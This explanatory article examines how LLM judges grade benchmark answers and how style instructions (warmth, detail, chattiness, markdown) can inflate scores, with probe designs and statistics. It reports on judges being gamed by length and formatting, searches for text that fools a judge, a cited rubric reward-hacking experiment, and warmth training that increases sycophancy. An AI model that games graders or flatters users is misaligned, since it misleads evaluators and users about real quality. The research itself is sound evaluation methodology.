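# Can prompt instructions to be warmer or more challenging inflate LLM-judged benchmark scores?

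## How does a language model grade another model's answers?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. For some prompts, a program can check a multiple-choice answer against a key or run code to see whether it works. But people also ask chatbots to draft a travel post about Hawaii, explain fiscal policy as if to a five-year-old, or help with a quarrel at work, and nobody can write an answer key for those requests. Since 2023, many benchmark builders have used another language model to grade such answers. This LLM judge receives a prompt and one or two answers, and outputs a score or a verdict.

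The judge model receives the whole answer, including its style as well as its content. Anyone who runs a model can easily change its style by adding an instruction before the conversation, such as to be warmer or to challenge the user more. If that instruction raises the model's benchmark score without improving its knowledge or reasoning, the score is misleading. How much this can happen depends partly on how the grading works.

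### Why use a model as the judge

Benchmarks use language models as judges mainly because they cost less than human graders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". Older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an answer matches a reference text, work badly on open-ended questions because two good answers can have few words in common. A judge model can grade hundreds of answers quickly and write a short reason for each verdict. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of grading one model at about $20 for 1,000 judgments. Prices have since fallen sharply. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs several of these benchmarks with a judge of the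 user's choice. With the open model Gemma 4 31B as the judge, a thousand judgments cost 25 cents. At that price, a developer can grade every intermediate version of a model in training.

Cheap grading by a language model is useful only if it matches human judgment. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, and random guessing would give 33%.

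Those six models differed widely in quality, however, which made the judging easier. One was GPT-4 itself and another was LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Agreement between GPT-4 and the humans ranged from about 70% for evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for pairs far apart in quality. Lushtaku and colleagues repeated the exercise on 20 newer and more closely matched models and found little agreement. They used Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and the general-purpose models they tested as judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17. The researchers did little better themselves, reaching only 0.2 when they relabelled 200 prompts by hand. When two answers are nearly equal in quality, people's preferences differ, so there is no settled human opinion for the judge to match.

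### One answer, one mark

Zheng and colleagues use the example question "What are some business etiquette norms when doing business in Japan?" A judge can grade an answer to it in two ways.

In rubric scoring, the judge scores a single answer against written criteria. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, with a follow-up to each question. Its standard grading prompt contains instructions to be impartial and to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", followed by the question about Japan and the answer. The judge writes a brief explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in a set format, so that a program can extract it. The program repeats this for all 160 turns and averages the ratings. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 averaged 8.99 and Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, averaged 6.39.

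That prompt doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8, or how much accuracy should count relative to depth. The scale therefore depends on the judge model and may differ from one judge to another. To constrain the grading of mathematics questions, the researchers added a worked reference answer to the prompt. In a small test of pairwise grading, GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution in 14 of 20 cases without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The Japan question has no such reference answer.

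Other rubrics divide the grade into separate scores. Samuel Paech's 2025 benchmark, EQ-Bench 3, tests models in role-plays such as a workplace conflict or a family argument. Its default judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scores each outcome on several criteria of emotional intelligence, and a program converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

### Two answers, one verdict

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. For the Japan question, Zheng and colleagues used one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B. Both answers listed seven points, many of them overlapping. With the GPT-3.5 answer shown first, GPT-4 picked it as the better one. Its stated reason was that the answer was more detailed and covered dress and language. When the researchers swapped the order and asked again, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer and again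 gave greater detail as the reason.

The grading prompt had told GPT-4 to ignore the order of the answers. In a larger test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and the two other judges were less consistent. Careful benchmarks therefore correct for order. The stricter method is to judge every pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Under that rule the Japan pair is a tie. Another method needs only one judgment per pair. It puts the answers in random order so that the errors cancel out over many prompts.

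A judge comparing two answers can also indicate how much better one is. Li and colleagues have the judge rate each pair on a five-step scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, so a heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. Lushtaku and colleagues combine the two ways of grading. Their judge sees both answers and gives each a mark from 0 to 10, and a formula converts the gap between the marks into a probability of winning. Marks of 10 and 1 give the higher-marked answer a 94% chance, and marks of 10 and 9 give it 57%. If two answers would otherwise tie, one extra mark, for whatever reason the judge gives it, therefore raises an answer's chance of winning by about seven percentage points.

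Pairwise comparison costs more than rubric scoring but separates models better. EQ-Bench 3 offers both. According to its instructions, judging costs about $1.50 for a rubric run and $10 to $20 for a pairwise run, and the rubric distinguishes models less well, especially the strongest ones, whose scores are close together.

### From verdicts to a rating

The simplest summary of many verdicts is a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins against a fixed opponent, called the anchor model. For example, if a model is compared with the anchor on 500 prompts and wins 275, ties 50 and loses 175, counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 300 out of 500, or 60%.

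AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people typed into an early chatbot demonstration, works in nearly this way. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a setup in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the anchor and the judge. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities. An anchor compared with itself scores 50%, the fixed midpoint of the scale. Arena-Hard, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, consists of 500 difficult prompts typed by real users. The judge compares each answer with the anchor's in both orders, which produces the 1,000 judgments.

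A model's win rate depends on its opponents. Winning 60% of the time is more impressive against a strong opponent than a weak one, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plain average hides this difference. The problem is worst when models face many different opponents, as they do on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The judges there are human, but benchmarks with LLM judges have adopted its way of calculating scores.

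The arithmetic is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every competitor a single number for strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When the two strengths are equal, A's chance of winning is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's strength increases relative to the other's. The strengths aren't directly observable, so a program searches for the values that make the full set of recorded wins and losses most likely.

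The Bradley-Terry method can rank models that have never been compared directly. Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C in two out of three (2 to 1). Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. This works only if the results are transitive, meaning that a model that beats B tends to beat the models B beats. Singh and colleagues add that the sample of comparisons must be unbiased and that a chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other. Transitivity can fail with LLM judges, which Lushtaku and colleagues give as one reason to distrust results that rest on a single anchor.

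Leaderboards usually print the strengths on the scale of the Elo system, which comes from chess. In its original form Elo adjusts a player's rating after each game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Chatbot Arena began that way and then switched to Bradley-Terry, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, judged better for statistical estimation. The familiar scale survived the change: multiplying a Bradley-Terry strength by 400/ln 10, or roughly 174, turns it into Elo points. An Elo score is thus a rating in which the difference between two models implies an expected win rate. If D is A's score minus B's, then

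expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), which is 0.64, so the stronger model should win 64 comparisons in 100. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead, and the 60% win rate in the example above corresponds to about 70 points. Only differences in points matter, since adding 500 points to every model wouldn't change any prediction.

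The fit uses only which model won each comparison, so a win adds the same amount to the model's rating whether it won by being right or by sounding pleasant.

### The score belongs to a model and its prompt

Before a conversation starts, a model usually receives a system prompt, a text that sets how it should behave. The judge's system prompt in MT-Bench is the block of instructions about impartiality and the six criteria. The model under test can also have one. A bank might tell its chatbot to be formal, and a language school might tell the same underlying model to be playful and to correct every mistake. The user normally does not see this text. Under MT-Bench's standard grading prompts, the judge does not see the tested model's system prompt either. It gets the user's question and the finished answer, but nothing that explains the answer's tone.

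A leaderboard lists a model by name, but the judge graded the answers that model gave under a particular prompt, even if the prompt was empty. Dubois and colleagues note that users usually think of an evaluation as measuring the model and forget that the prompt is part of the system. They conclude that a benchmark should not depend too heavily on how someone prompts the model. That is reasonable when the prompt only changes the wording. But a system prompt can also supply facts or a method for solving a problem, and then we should expect better answers and a higher score. A style instruction only asks for a manner of answering, without supplying facts or a method.

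Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is "Ten minutes, then straight into cold water." Another gives the same instructions but opens with "Good question, and an easy one to get right" and ends with "enjoy your breakfast!" If the benchmark is meant to measure the accuracy of cooking advice, and the judge gives the plain answer a 7 and the friendly one an 8, the extra point is score inflation, which is a rise in score without a matching rise in the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. On a test of emotional support, such as EQ-Bench 3, a friendlier tone may be part of the skill being tested, so the extra point could be deserved.

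Pairwise comparison can inflate a score just as rubric scoring can. If a judge picked the friendly version over the plain one six times out of ten, even though its advice on eggs was no better, the Elo formula would place the model with the style instruction about 70 points above the same model without it.

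## How can one test whether a style instruction inflates the score?

In the egg example, we assumed that the friendly answer scored higher because of its tone and that its advice was no better. With a real benchmark, researchers have to establish both. They can use a style probe, an experiment in which they change only the style instruction and measure the change in score.

### Keeping everything else the same

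The researcher runs one model on the same set of prompts several times, changing only the system prompt, and has one judge grade all the answers with the same grading prompt. The model and judge versions must stay fixed, because companies update the models behind a product name. In pairwise comparison, the anchor model's stored answers should also stay fixed.

It is also better to leave the model's temperature alone and collect several answers to each prompt. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each next word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against turning it down to zero to remove the randomness, unless one wants to study the model at that setting, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the scores noisier. Miller's example is a set of true/false questions on which the model's chance of being right is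 spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each of those chances becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

### Five versions of the system prompt

The simplest test compares two versions, called arms. One has no system prompt and shows how the model scores by default, and the other has the system prompt "be warmer". These arms differ in two ways, because the second both adds a system prompt and asks for warmth. Li and colleagues, who tested instructions about detail, chattiness and formatting on Arena-Hard, began each instruction with "You are a helpful assistant who". Those opening words could in principle cause a change from the default score.

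One can compare the style instruction with a placebo prompt, a neutral text of about the same length, such as "You are an assistant. People will send you messages. Read each message and write a reply." If the placebo raises the score as much as the warm prompt does, warmth isn't the cause. The placebo shouldn't ask for care or accuracy, because those requests might improve the answers.

The next two arms use the instructions being tested, such as "Be friendly and show the user that you care how things turn out" for the warm arm and "Question weak assumptions and tell the user when you disagree" for the challenging arm. Comparing each arm with the placebo gives the effect of its instruction. Comparing the two arms with each other shows whether the judge favours one manner in particular or any answer with some character. The challenging instruction is less purely stylistic, because a model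 that looks for weak assumptions may find a real mistake in the user's question and deserve a higher mark.

The last arm asks for the opposite style, such as a colder manner. If warmth causes the gain, the cold prompt should lower the score or leave it unchanged. If the cold prompt raises the score just as much, the gain must come from something the two prompts share.

The closest published precedent for this design is a training experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained five language models further on warm replies and counted their factual errors. Their main results measure accuracy, so they don't directly test score inflation. But they faced a similar problem, because any extra training might damage a model. They therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations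 with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models did not show the consistent loss of accuracy that the warm ones did, so the training process itself is unlikely to explain that loss. The researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. A cold system prompt has the same limitation, since it may also make answers shorter.

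Two extra runs show whether the probe works. The first repeats the placebo arm, which should give a difference near zero. Any difference that does appear is a first estimate of the noise floor, the variation in scores when nothing about the tested model has changed. The second uses an instruction that should raise the score, such as a request for more detail, which raised scores on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. If even that has no visible effect, the probe is too weak to detect a smaller one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method by Kaplan (2026) that includes both checks.

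### Did the answers become warmer?

If the warm prompt leaves the score unchanged, warmth may not affect the judge's scores, or the model may not have followed the instruction to be warmer. A manipulation check, which measures the style of the answers directly, shows whether they became warmer.

Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic measure of warmth that earlier researchers had validated against human opinion. A small language model, GPT-2, calculates how probable a text is after openings such as "My friend said" and after openings such as "The stranger said". The more probable the text is after the friend openings than after the stranger openings, the higher its warmth score. People who rated a sample of the answers also found the trained models warmer.

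A program can measure length and formatting by counting. Li and colleagues report the average answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists in each arm. They give no such figure for chattiness, so we can't tell from their results how chatty the models became when told to be.

EQ-Bench comes close to providing a ready-made check for warmth and challenge. Its judge rates each model from 0 to 10 on traits that include "Warm" (a friendly and kind tone) and "Assertive" (which covers pushing back when needed). These ratings don't enter the Elo score, but they still come from an LLM judge, and an answer it rates well overall may get inflated ratings on every trait. Ratings from people who don't know which arm an answer came from are safer, even if they cover only a sample.

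The researcher should also measure properties the instruction was not meant to change, especially length. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877, so the researchers adjusted for length in their analysis. If a warm prompt made answers longer instead, some of the gain in judge score might be a reward for length.

### Did the answers become better?

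The researcher needs a separate measure of the quality that the benchmark is meant to test. They can't establish from the judge's score alone that the gain is inflation, because the reliability of that score is in doubt.

Where questions have a right answer, that measure can be the share of correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues used questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Another language model, GPT-4o, marked the answers, and the researchers compared its marks with human ones on 470 outputs.

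The result can depend heavily on the choice of questions. The same warm models made more mistakes than the originals when they answered questions in free text, but they did about as well on two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics), apart from one small model that scored lower on MMLU. A researcher who had looked only at those tests would have concluded that warmth barely reduced accuracy. The separate measure should therefore use the same kind of prompt and answer as the benchmark, and ideally the same answers that the judge graded.

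Many benchmark prompts have no right answer. For these, the best available measure is blind human rating, in which people read the answers in random order without knowing which ones were written under the style instruction. But people also like friendly answers, as LLM judges do, so asking which answer they prefer could introduce the same bias. Narrower questions are better, such as whether the advice contains an error, leaves out something important, or would work.

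With both measurements in hand, there are four basic outcomes.

| Judge score | Separate measure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Flat | Score inflation |
| Up | Up | The answers improved, and at least part of the gain is deserved |
| Flat | Up | The answers improved, but the judge missed it |
| Flat | Flat | No sign of inflation, provided that the style did change |

The separate measure can also fall while the judge score rises. This is a worse form of inflation because the model then gets a higher score for performing worse.

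The bottom row can be misleading because, as Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, a judge can look immune to style when it gives nearly everything the same score. They studied judges of scientific ideas and included versions of each idea with the substance removed, with a logical flaw added, and with more substance added. A judge that can't tell these versions apart is useless, however steady its scores are. A style probe can check for this by including a few deliberately damaged answers among the ordinary ones.

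### Instructing a model or rewriting its answer

So far the probe has consisted of instructing the model and grading its responses. This shows how much a developer would gain by adding the instruction, but not why. A model told to be warm may also drop a caution about a medicine's side effects or add a useful suggestion about whom to call, and the judge grades those changes together with the tone.

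One can instead rewrite an existing answer in another style while keeping its content the same. If the score changes, the judge must be reacting to the rewriting. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had GPT-4o alter answers, including their emotional tone. In one example, a plain statement about two numbers is rewritten to open with "Regrettably" and include a lament about the cruelty of reality. The alterations had to be noticeable, but they also had to leave the answer's correctness unchanged and preserve its meaning as far as possible. The researchers also had the judge grade the unaltered answers a second time, because judges sometimes change their verdict even when the answer is the same. Only changes beyond that rate can be attributed to the style.

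Rewriting needs its own control, because a language model tends to polish any text it rewrites. Ji and colleagues used 15 versions of each of 600 scientific ideas, including the original text, a plain version without rhetoric, and a paraphrase that only reworded the original. If the paraphrase alone changes the score, a researcher can't attribute the whole effect of a "grand" or "overconfident" version to its style.

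Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how large this error can be. They studied reward models, a close relative of LLM judges that give answers a numerical score and are mostly used to train other models. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typing errors, which began "It wsa great", changing only whether it started with a vowel. GPT-4o did so but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the reward model disliked reviews that start with a vowel.

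They addressed this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o turned the new review back into one that started with a vowel, and they compared the two rewritten versions. Both now had correct spelling and both scored −5.6, so the apparent effect of the first letter disappeared. To test warmth, a researcher would rewrite an answer to be colder, rewrite the result to be warm again, and compare the two rewrites.

This cancels side effects only if they are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the style. Warmth may well break the first condition. A rewriter might add a sentence of sympathy to make a text warmer and delete one to make it colder, so the warmer text would still be longer after both rewrites. Reber and colleagues also admit that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, so people have to read the texts and decide whether only the intended trait has changed.

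Rewriting answers to be warmer can't predict how far a leaderboard score would move, because a rewritten answer isn't what the model would have written under a warm prompt. Instructing the model to be warmer does predict that, but it mixes the judge's reaction to tone with the effect of changes in content. Using both methods on the same prompts helps separate the two effects. Suppose a warm prompt raises the average score by 3 points, and rewriting the default answers to be equally warm raises it by 1. Then tone probably accounts for about a third of the gain, and the researcher should look for changes in content to explain the rest.

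Both methods start with an instruction that a company might give for its own reasons and measure how much it changes the score. A search for text that fools the judge instead tries many strings or instructions and keeps whatever raises the score most, whether or not any user would want the result. That shows how far a determined person could push the benchmark. To keep a style probe from becoming such a search, the wording has to be settled before anyone sees the scores. Someone who tries twenty versions of "be warmer" and reports the best one has carried out a small search, and part of the reported gain will be luck. Writing several versions in advance and averaging over all of them avoids this, and having several versions also shows whether the result depends on one phrase.

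### How many prompts are enough?

Some scenarios are harder than others, and a model tends to score low on the hard ones whatever its tone. The probe can remove much of this variation by subtracting within each scenario. The researcher takes the score under the warm prompt minus the score under the placebo, and then averages these paired differences. If d is their mean, s their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) and n the number of scenarios, then

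standard error = s / √n

95% interval = d ± 1.96 × s / √n

The standard error measures how far the mean is likely to be off by chance. The interval is a range of plausible values for the true gain. If it includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

In an invented example, the warm prompt beats the placebo by an average of 3 points on a rubric from 0 to 100, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 12. The benchmark has 45 scenarios, a realistic size, since EQ-Bench's *EQBench3 Report* on the model Gemma 2 9B lists 44. The standard error is 12/√45 = 1.79, so the 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.79, or −0.51 to 6.51. It includes zero, so the 3 points could be chance.

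With 200 scenarios and the same mean and spread, the standard error is 12/√200 = 0.85, and 1.96 × 0.85 = 1.66. The interval now runs from 1.34 to 4.66 and excludes zero.

Pairing the scores by scenario makes the estimate much more precise here. Suppose that the scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 20 because the scenarios vary so much in difficulty. A researcher who compared the two averages as if they came from unrelated sets of scenarios would get a standard error of √(20²/200 + 20²/200) = 2. The interval would then run from −0.92 to 6.92. Because it includes zero, the researcher couldn't distinguish the effect from noise, even with 200 scenarios.

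Collecting more answers to existing scenarios is easier than writing new ones, and EQ-Bench has a setting for it. Miller's formulas show how much the extra answers help. The variance of the paired differences, 12² = 144 in the example, has two parts: one from real differences between scenarios in how much warmth helps, and one from the randomness of individual answers. Only the random part shrinks with repetition. If it makes up 100 of the 144, collecting five answers per scenario in each arm reduces it to 20, which lowers the total variance to 64 and the standard deviation to 8. With 45 scenarios, the standard error becomes 8/√45 = 1.19, and the interval runs from 0.66 to 5.34, which excludes zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining pairing with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller than an ordinary analysis can.

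The five answers to a scenario must go into the calculation as one average. Treating all 225 answers as separate scenarios would give a standard error of 12/√225 = 0.80, which is a third too small and makes the result look more certain than it is. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

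A researcher can also work out the necessary size beforehand. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ points, Miller's formula requires about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

Detecting a gain of 3 points when the standard deviation is 12 takes about 126 scenarios. With only 45, the smallest gain the probe would detect as reliably is about 5 points.

Showing that a measure stayed flat takes far more data. The interval from −0.51 to 6.51 includes both zero and a gain of 6 points, so it is not evidence that the warm prompt had no effect. To call a measure flat, a researcher has to set bounds in advance for changes too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within them. If the bounds are one point either way and the standard deviation is still 12, this takes at least 554 scenarios, even when the observed mean change is exactly zero.

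A claim of inflation says that the score rose but quality did not, so the separate measure of quality needs enough questions to detect a change. Measuring accuracy precisely can take many questions. In an example with made-up but reasonable values, Miller needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points. A test with 45 scenarios might well detect a large jump in the judge's score but be too small to show whether the answers had improved.

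## How far do instructions about length, detail and formatting move scores?

The two clearest published tests of style instructions date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. One used AlpacaEval and the other Arena-Hard, so both relied on pairwise comparison. They covered requests for length, detail, chattiness and formatting, but not warmth or challenge.

### Concise and detailed answers on AlpacaEval

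Dubois and colleagues tested six models on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They compared each model's default answers with its answers when told "Answer with as much detail as possible" and when told to be as concise as possible while still including all necessary information. As usual on AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline, so its own default score is 50%.

| Model | Win rate, concise (%) | Win rate, default (%) | Win rate, detailed (%) |
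|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

All six models scored higher when asked for detail and lower when asked to be concise. The effect was large enough to change their ranking. GPT-4 Turbo was by far the strongest model in the group, but when asked to be concise, it scored below Mixtral, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 when they were asked for detail.

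The weaker models' gains look small in percentage points because those models start near the bottom of the scale. The Elo formula converts Claude 2.1's rise from 15.7% to 24.4% into about 96 points, nearly as much as the 102 points that GPT-4 Turbo gained over its own default answers. Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, gained only about 20 points, perhaps because it had little detail to add.

Dubois and colleagues call a metric "length gameable" if asking a model to be more or less verbose significantly changes its score. They measure this with a normalised standard deviation, the spread of a model's three scores relative to their size. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives about 38% for Claude 2.1 and 15% for Alpaca 7B. For AlpacaEval overall, they report 25% before any correction for length.

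Gameability in this sense is broader than score inflation because it measures how much the score depends on the instruction, whether or not the answers improved. If the detailed answers were more useful, AlpacaEval would still count as length gameable, even though some of the extra wins would be deserved.

### Detail, chattiness and markdown on Arena-Hard

Li and colleagues tested detail separately from chattiness and formatting. Their four system prompts all began "You are a helpful assistant who" and ended with "thoroughly explains things with as much detail as possible", "is chatty", "uses as much markdown as possible" or "never uses markdown". Markdown is the simple code chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts against those of an older GPT-4.

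The table gives each model's score, with the average length of its answers in brackets. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Gemini-1.5-Flash | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 (606) | 78.6 (729) | 23.1 (323) |
| Detailed | 53.5 (834) | 80.0 (1,035) | 25.6 (416) |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 (601) | 74.5 (793) | 22.0 (328) |
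| Chatty | 44.3 (623) | 68.2 (808) | 17.1 (286) |
| No markdown | 37.5 (522) | 61.7 (574) | 18.0 (269) |

Asking for detail gave every model its highest score, but the gains were uneven. Llama gained 9 points, GPT-3.5 2.5 and Gemini 1.4, although Gemini's answers grew by the largest proportion. On the main Arena-Hard leaderboard, the 95% intervals for these models extend two to three points either way, so only Llama's gain is clearly larger than the usual uncertainty.

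Asking for chattiness did not help any of the models. Llama's score hardly moved, GPT-3.5 lost 6 points and Gemini lost more than 10. Gemini's chatty answers were about 11% longer than its default ones, so length alone can't explain the judge's scores. This instruction is the closest of the four to asking for warmth, though a chatty answer isn't necessarily a warm one.

All three models lost points when told never to use markdown, from about 5 for GPT-3.5 to 17 for Gemini. Telling them to use as much as possible didn't produce a corresponding gain. Llama used three times as many headings per token and more than twice as much bold text, but its score rose by only 0.4. The default answers already contained plenty of lists and bold text, so the judge may have scored some formatting above none without rewarding more of it.

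The losses from banning markdown are hard to attribute to formatting alone, because the answers also became 14 to 21% shorter. Gemini lost 17 points even though it still used about two-thirds as much bold text per token as before and nearly as many lists. Llama removed most of its bold text but lost 7 points. If missing markdown were the main cause, we would expect Llama to have lost more than Gemini.

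One possible explanation is that adding any system prompt of this kind hurt Gemini, which lost points under three of the four instructions. Li and colleagues did not include a placebo prompt to test this. If the shared opening words did lower Gemini's score, the request for detail helped it by more than the 1.4 points in the table.

### Nobody checked whether the longer answers were better

Neither probe included a separate measure of quality, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from useful additions, such as a missing step, and how much came from padding. Statistical adjustment for style shrinks the advantage of the detailed answers, but it can't separate useful additions from padding either.

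The judge's instructions make this harder to interpret. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), Arena-Hard's standard criteria include both concision and missing information. So a longer answer should lose credit for wordiness and gain credit for completeness, but the criteria don't set the relative weight of the two.

### Do newer judges still prefer long, formatted answers?

No one seems to have published a rerun of either probe with current models. According to Yorke, the documentation for Arena-Hard's second version now lists a Gemini 2.5 judge with style control as the official configuration. Yorke's experiments vary the judge's instructions and keep the answers fixed, so they don't show how much asking a model for detail would raise its score today.

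The best evidence on newer judges comes from rewritten answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another set, the answers had the same content, but one used markdown and the other plain prose. The preference score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or markdown answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no overall preference.

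| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the judges preferred the longer answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, although with 50 pairs that could be chance. All five did much better when the longer answer had more real content. When Soumik cut one answer short, each judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

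The preference for markdown was more consistent, except in GPT-4o. Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. The four judges with a strong preference for markdown chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is small, but it suggests that these judges favor markdown more than human readers do.

Rewritten answers can't show how many points a system prompt would add, but these results suggest that the effect depends on the judge. A request for detail that raises scores under Gemini 2.5 Pro might leave them unchanged under Claude Sonnet 4 if the extra text is only padding.

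Newer models also differ greatly in how much they write by default. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) lists raw and length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores for 23 models, most of them newer than those in the AlpacaEval probe. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a raw win rate of 71.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 32.0%. Adjusting for length changed these to 53.9% and 46.5%, shrinking the gap from about 40 points to about 7. This comparison doesn't involve any style instruction, and the two models differ in many ways besides length, but it suggests that length still had a large influence on raw AlpacaEval scores for later models.

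### Longer answers on rubric benchmarks

Researchers have repeated the length experiment more directly on medical benchmarks with rubric scoring. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the 2024 probes. Its judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, marks each criterion on a physician-written list as met or not met. The score is the share of available points earned, but an answer that contains any of the listed dangerous errors earns nothing.

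DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max responded to 406 clinical scenarios in Chinese, with three versions of the request. One asked the model to interpret the report "concisely but completely", one asked for an interpretation, and one asked for a detailed interpretation. Between the concise and detailed versions, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek and from about 820 to 2,520 for Qwen.

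Scores rose with length for both models, by an average of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 100. The four separate estimates, one for each model on each of two kinds of scenario, ranged from 4.2 to 7.9 points, and none of their confidence intervals included zero. At the average rate, a detailed answer would score roughly 8 to 10 points higher than a concise one.

Zhao and colleagues note that this slope combines the effects of length and content. Content may well explain much of it, because the rubric rewards specific items, such as a diagnosis or calculation, and a longer answer has more chances to include them. In a separate check on DeepSeek's answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 criteria, so it mostly gave credit for points the answers actually contained. But that check didn't compare concise answers with detailed ones, so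 it can't rule out that the judge scored the detailed ones more leniently.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a training experiment. A model trained to earn high rubric scores went from an average of 2,086 characters per answer to 5,778. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with whether answers met criteria that required something to be absent. This correlation doesn't prove that length caused the higher scores, but it suggests that the makeup of a rubric matters, because one that mostly lists things to include rewards a model for including more.

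Some rubric benchmarks now subtract points for length. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of clinicians' conversations with models, deducts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters above 2,000. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same formula to HealthBench Hard at a steeper rate of 7.84 points. On that test, KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and GPT-5.6-sol wrote about 1,700. The reported figures imply unadjusted scores of roughly 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6-sol. The adjusted scores are 25 and 41, which reverses the ranking.

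Such a penalty can also let an instruction to write less raise scores. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that answers clinical questions. Its developers added length guidance, including a cap of 3,000 characters, and tested it on all 525 HealthBench Professional examples. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. The score rose by 1.06 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge but fell by 1.86 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

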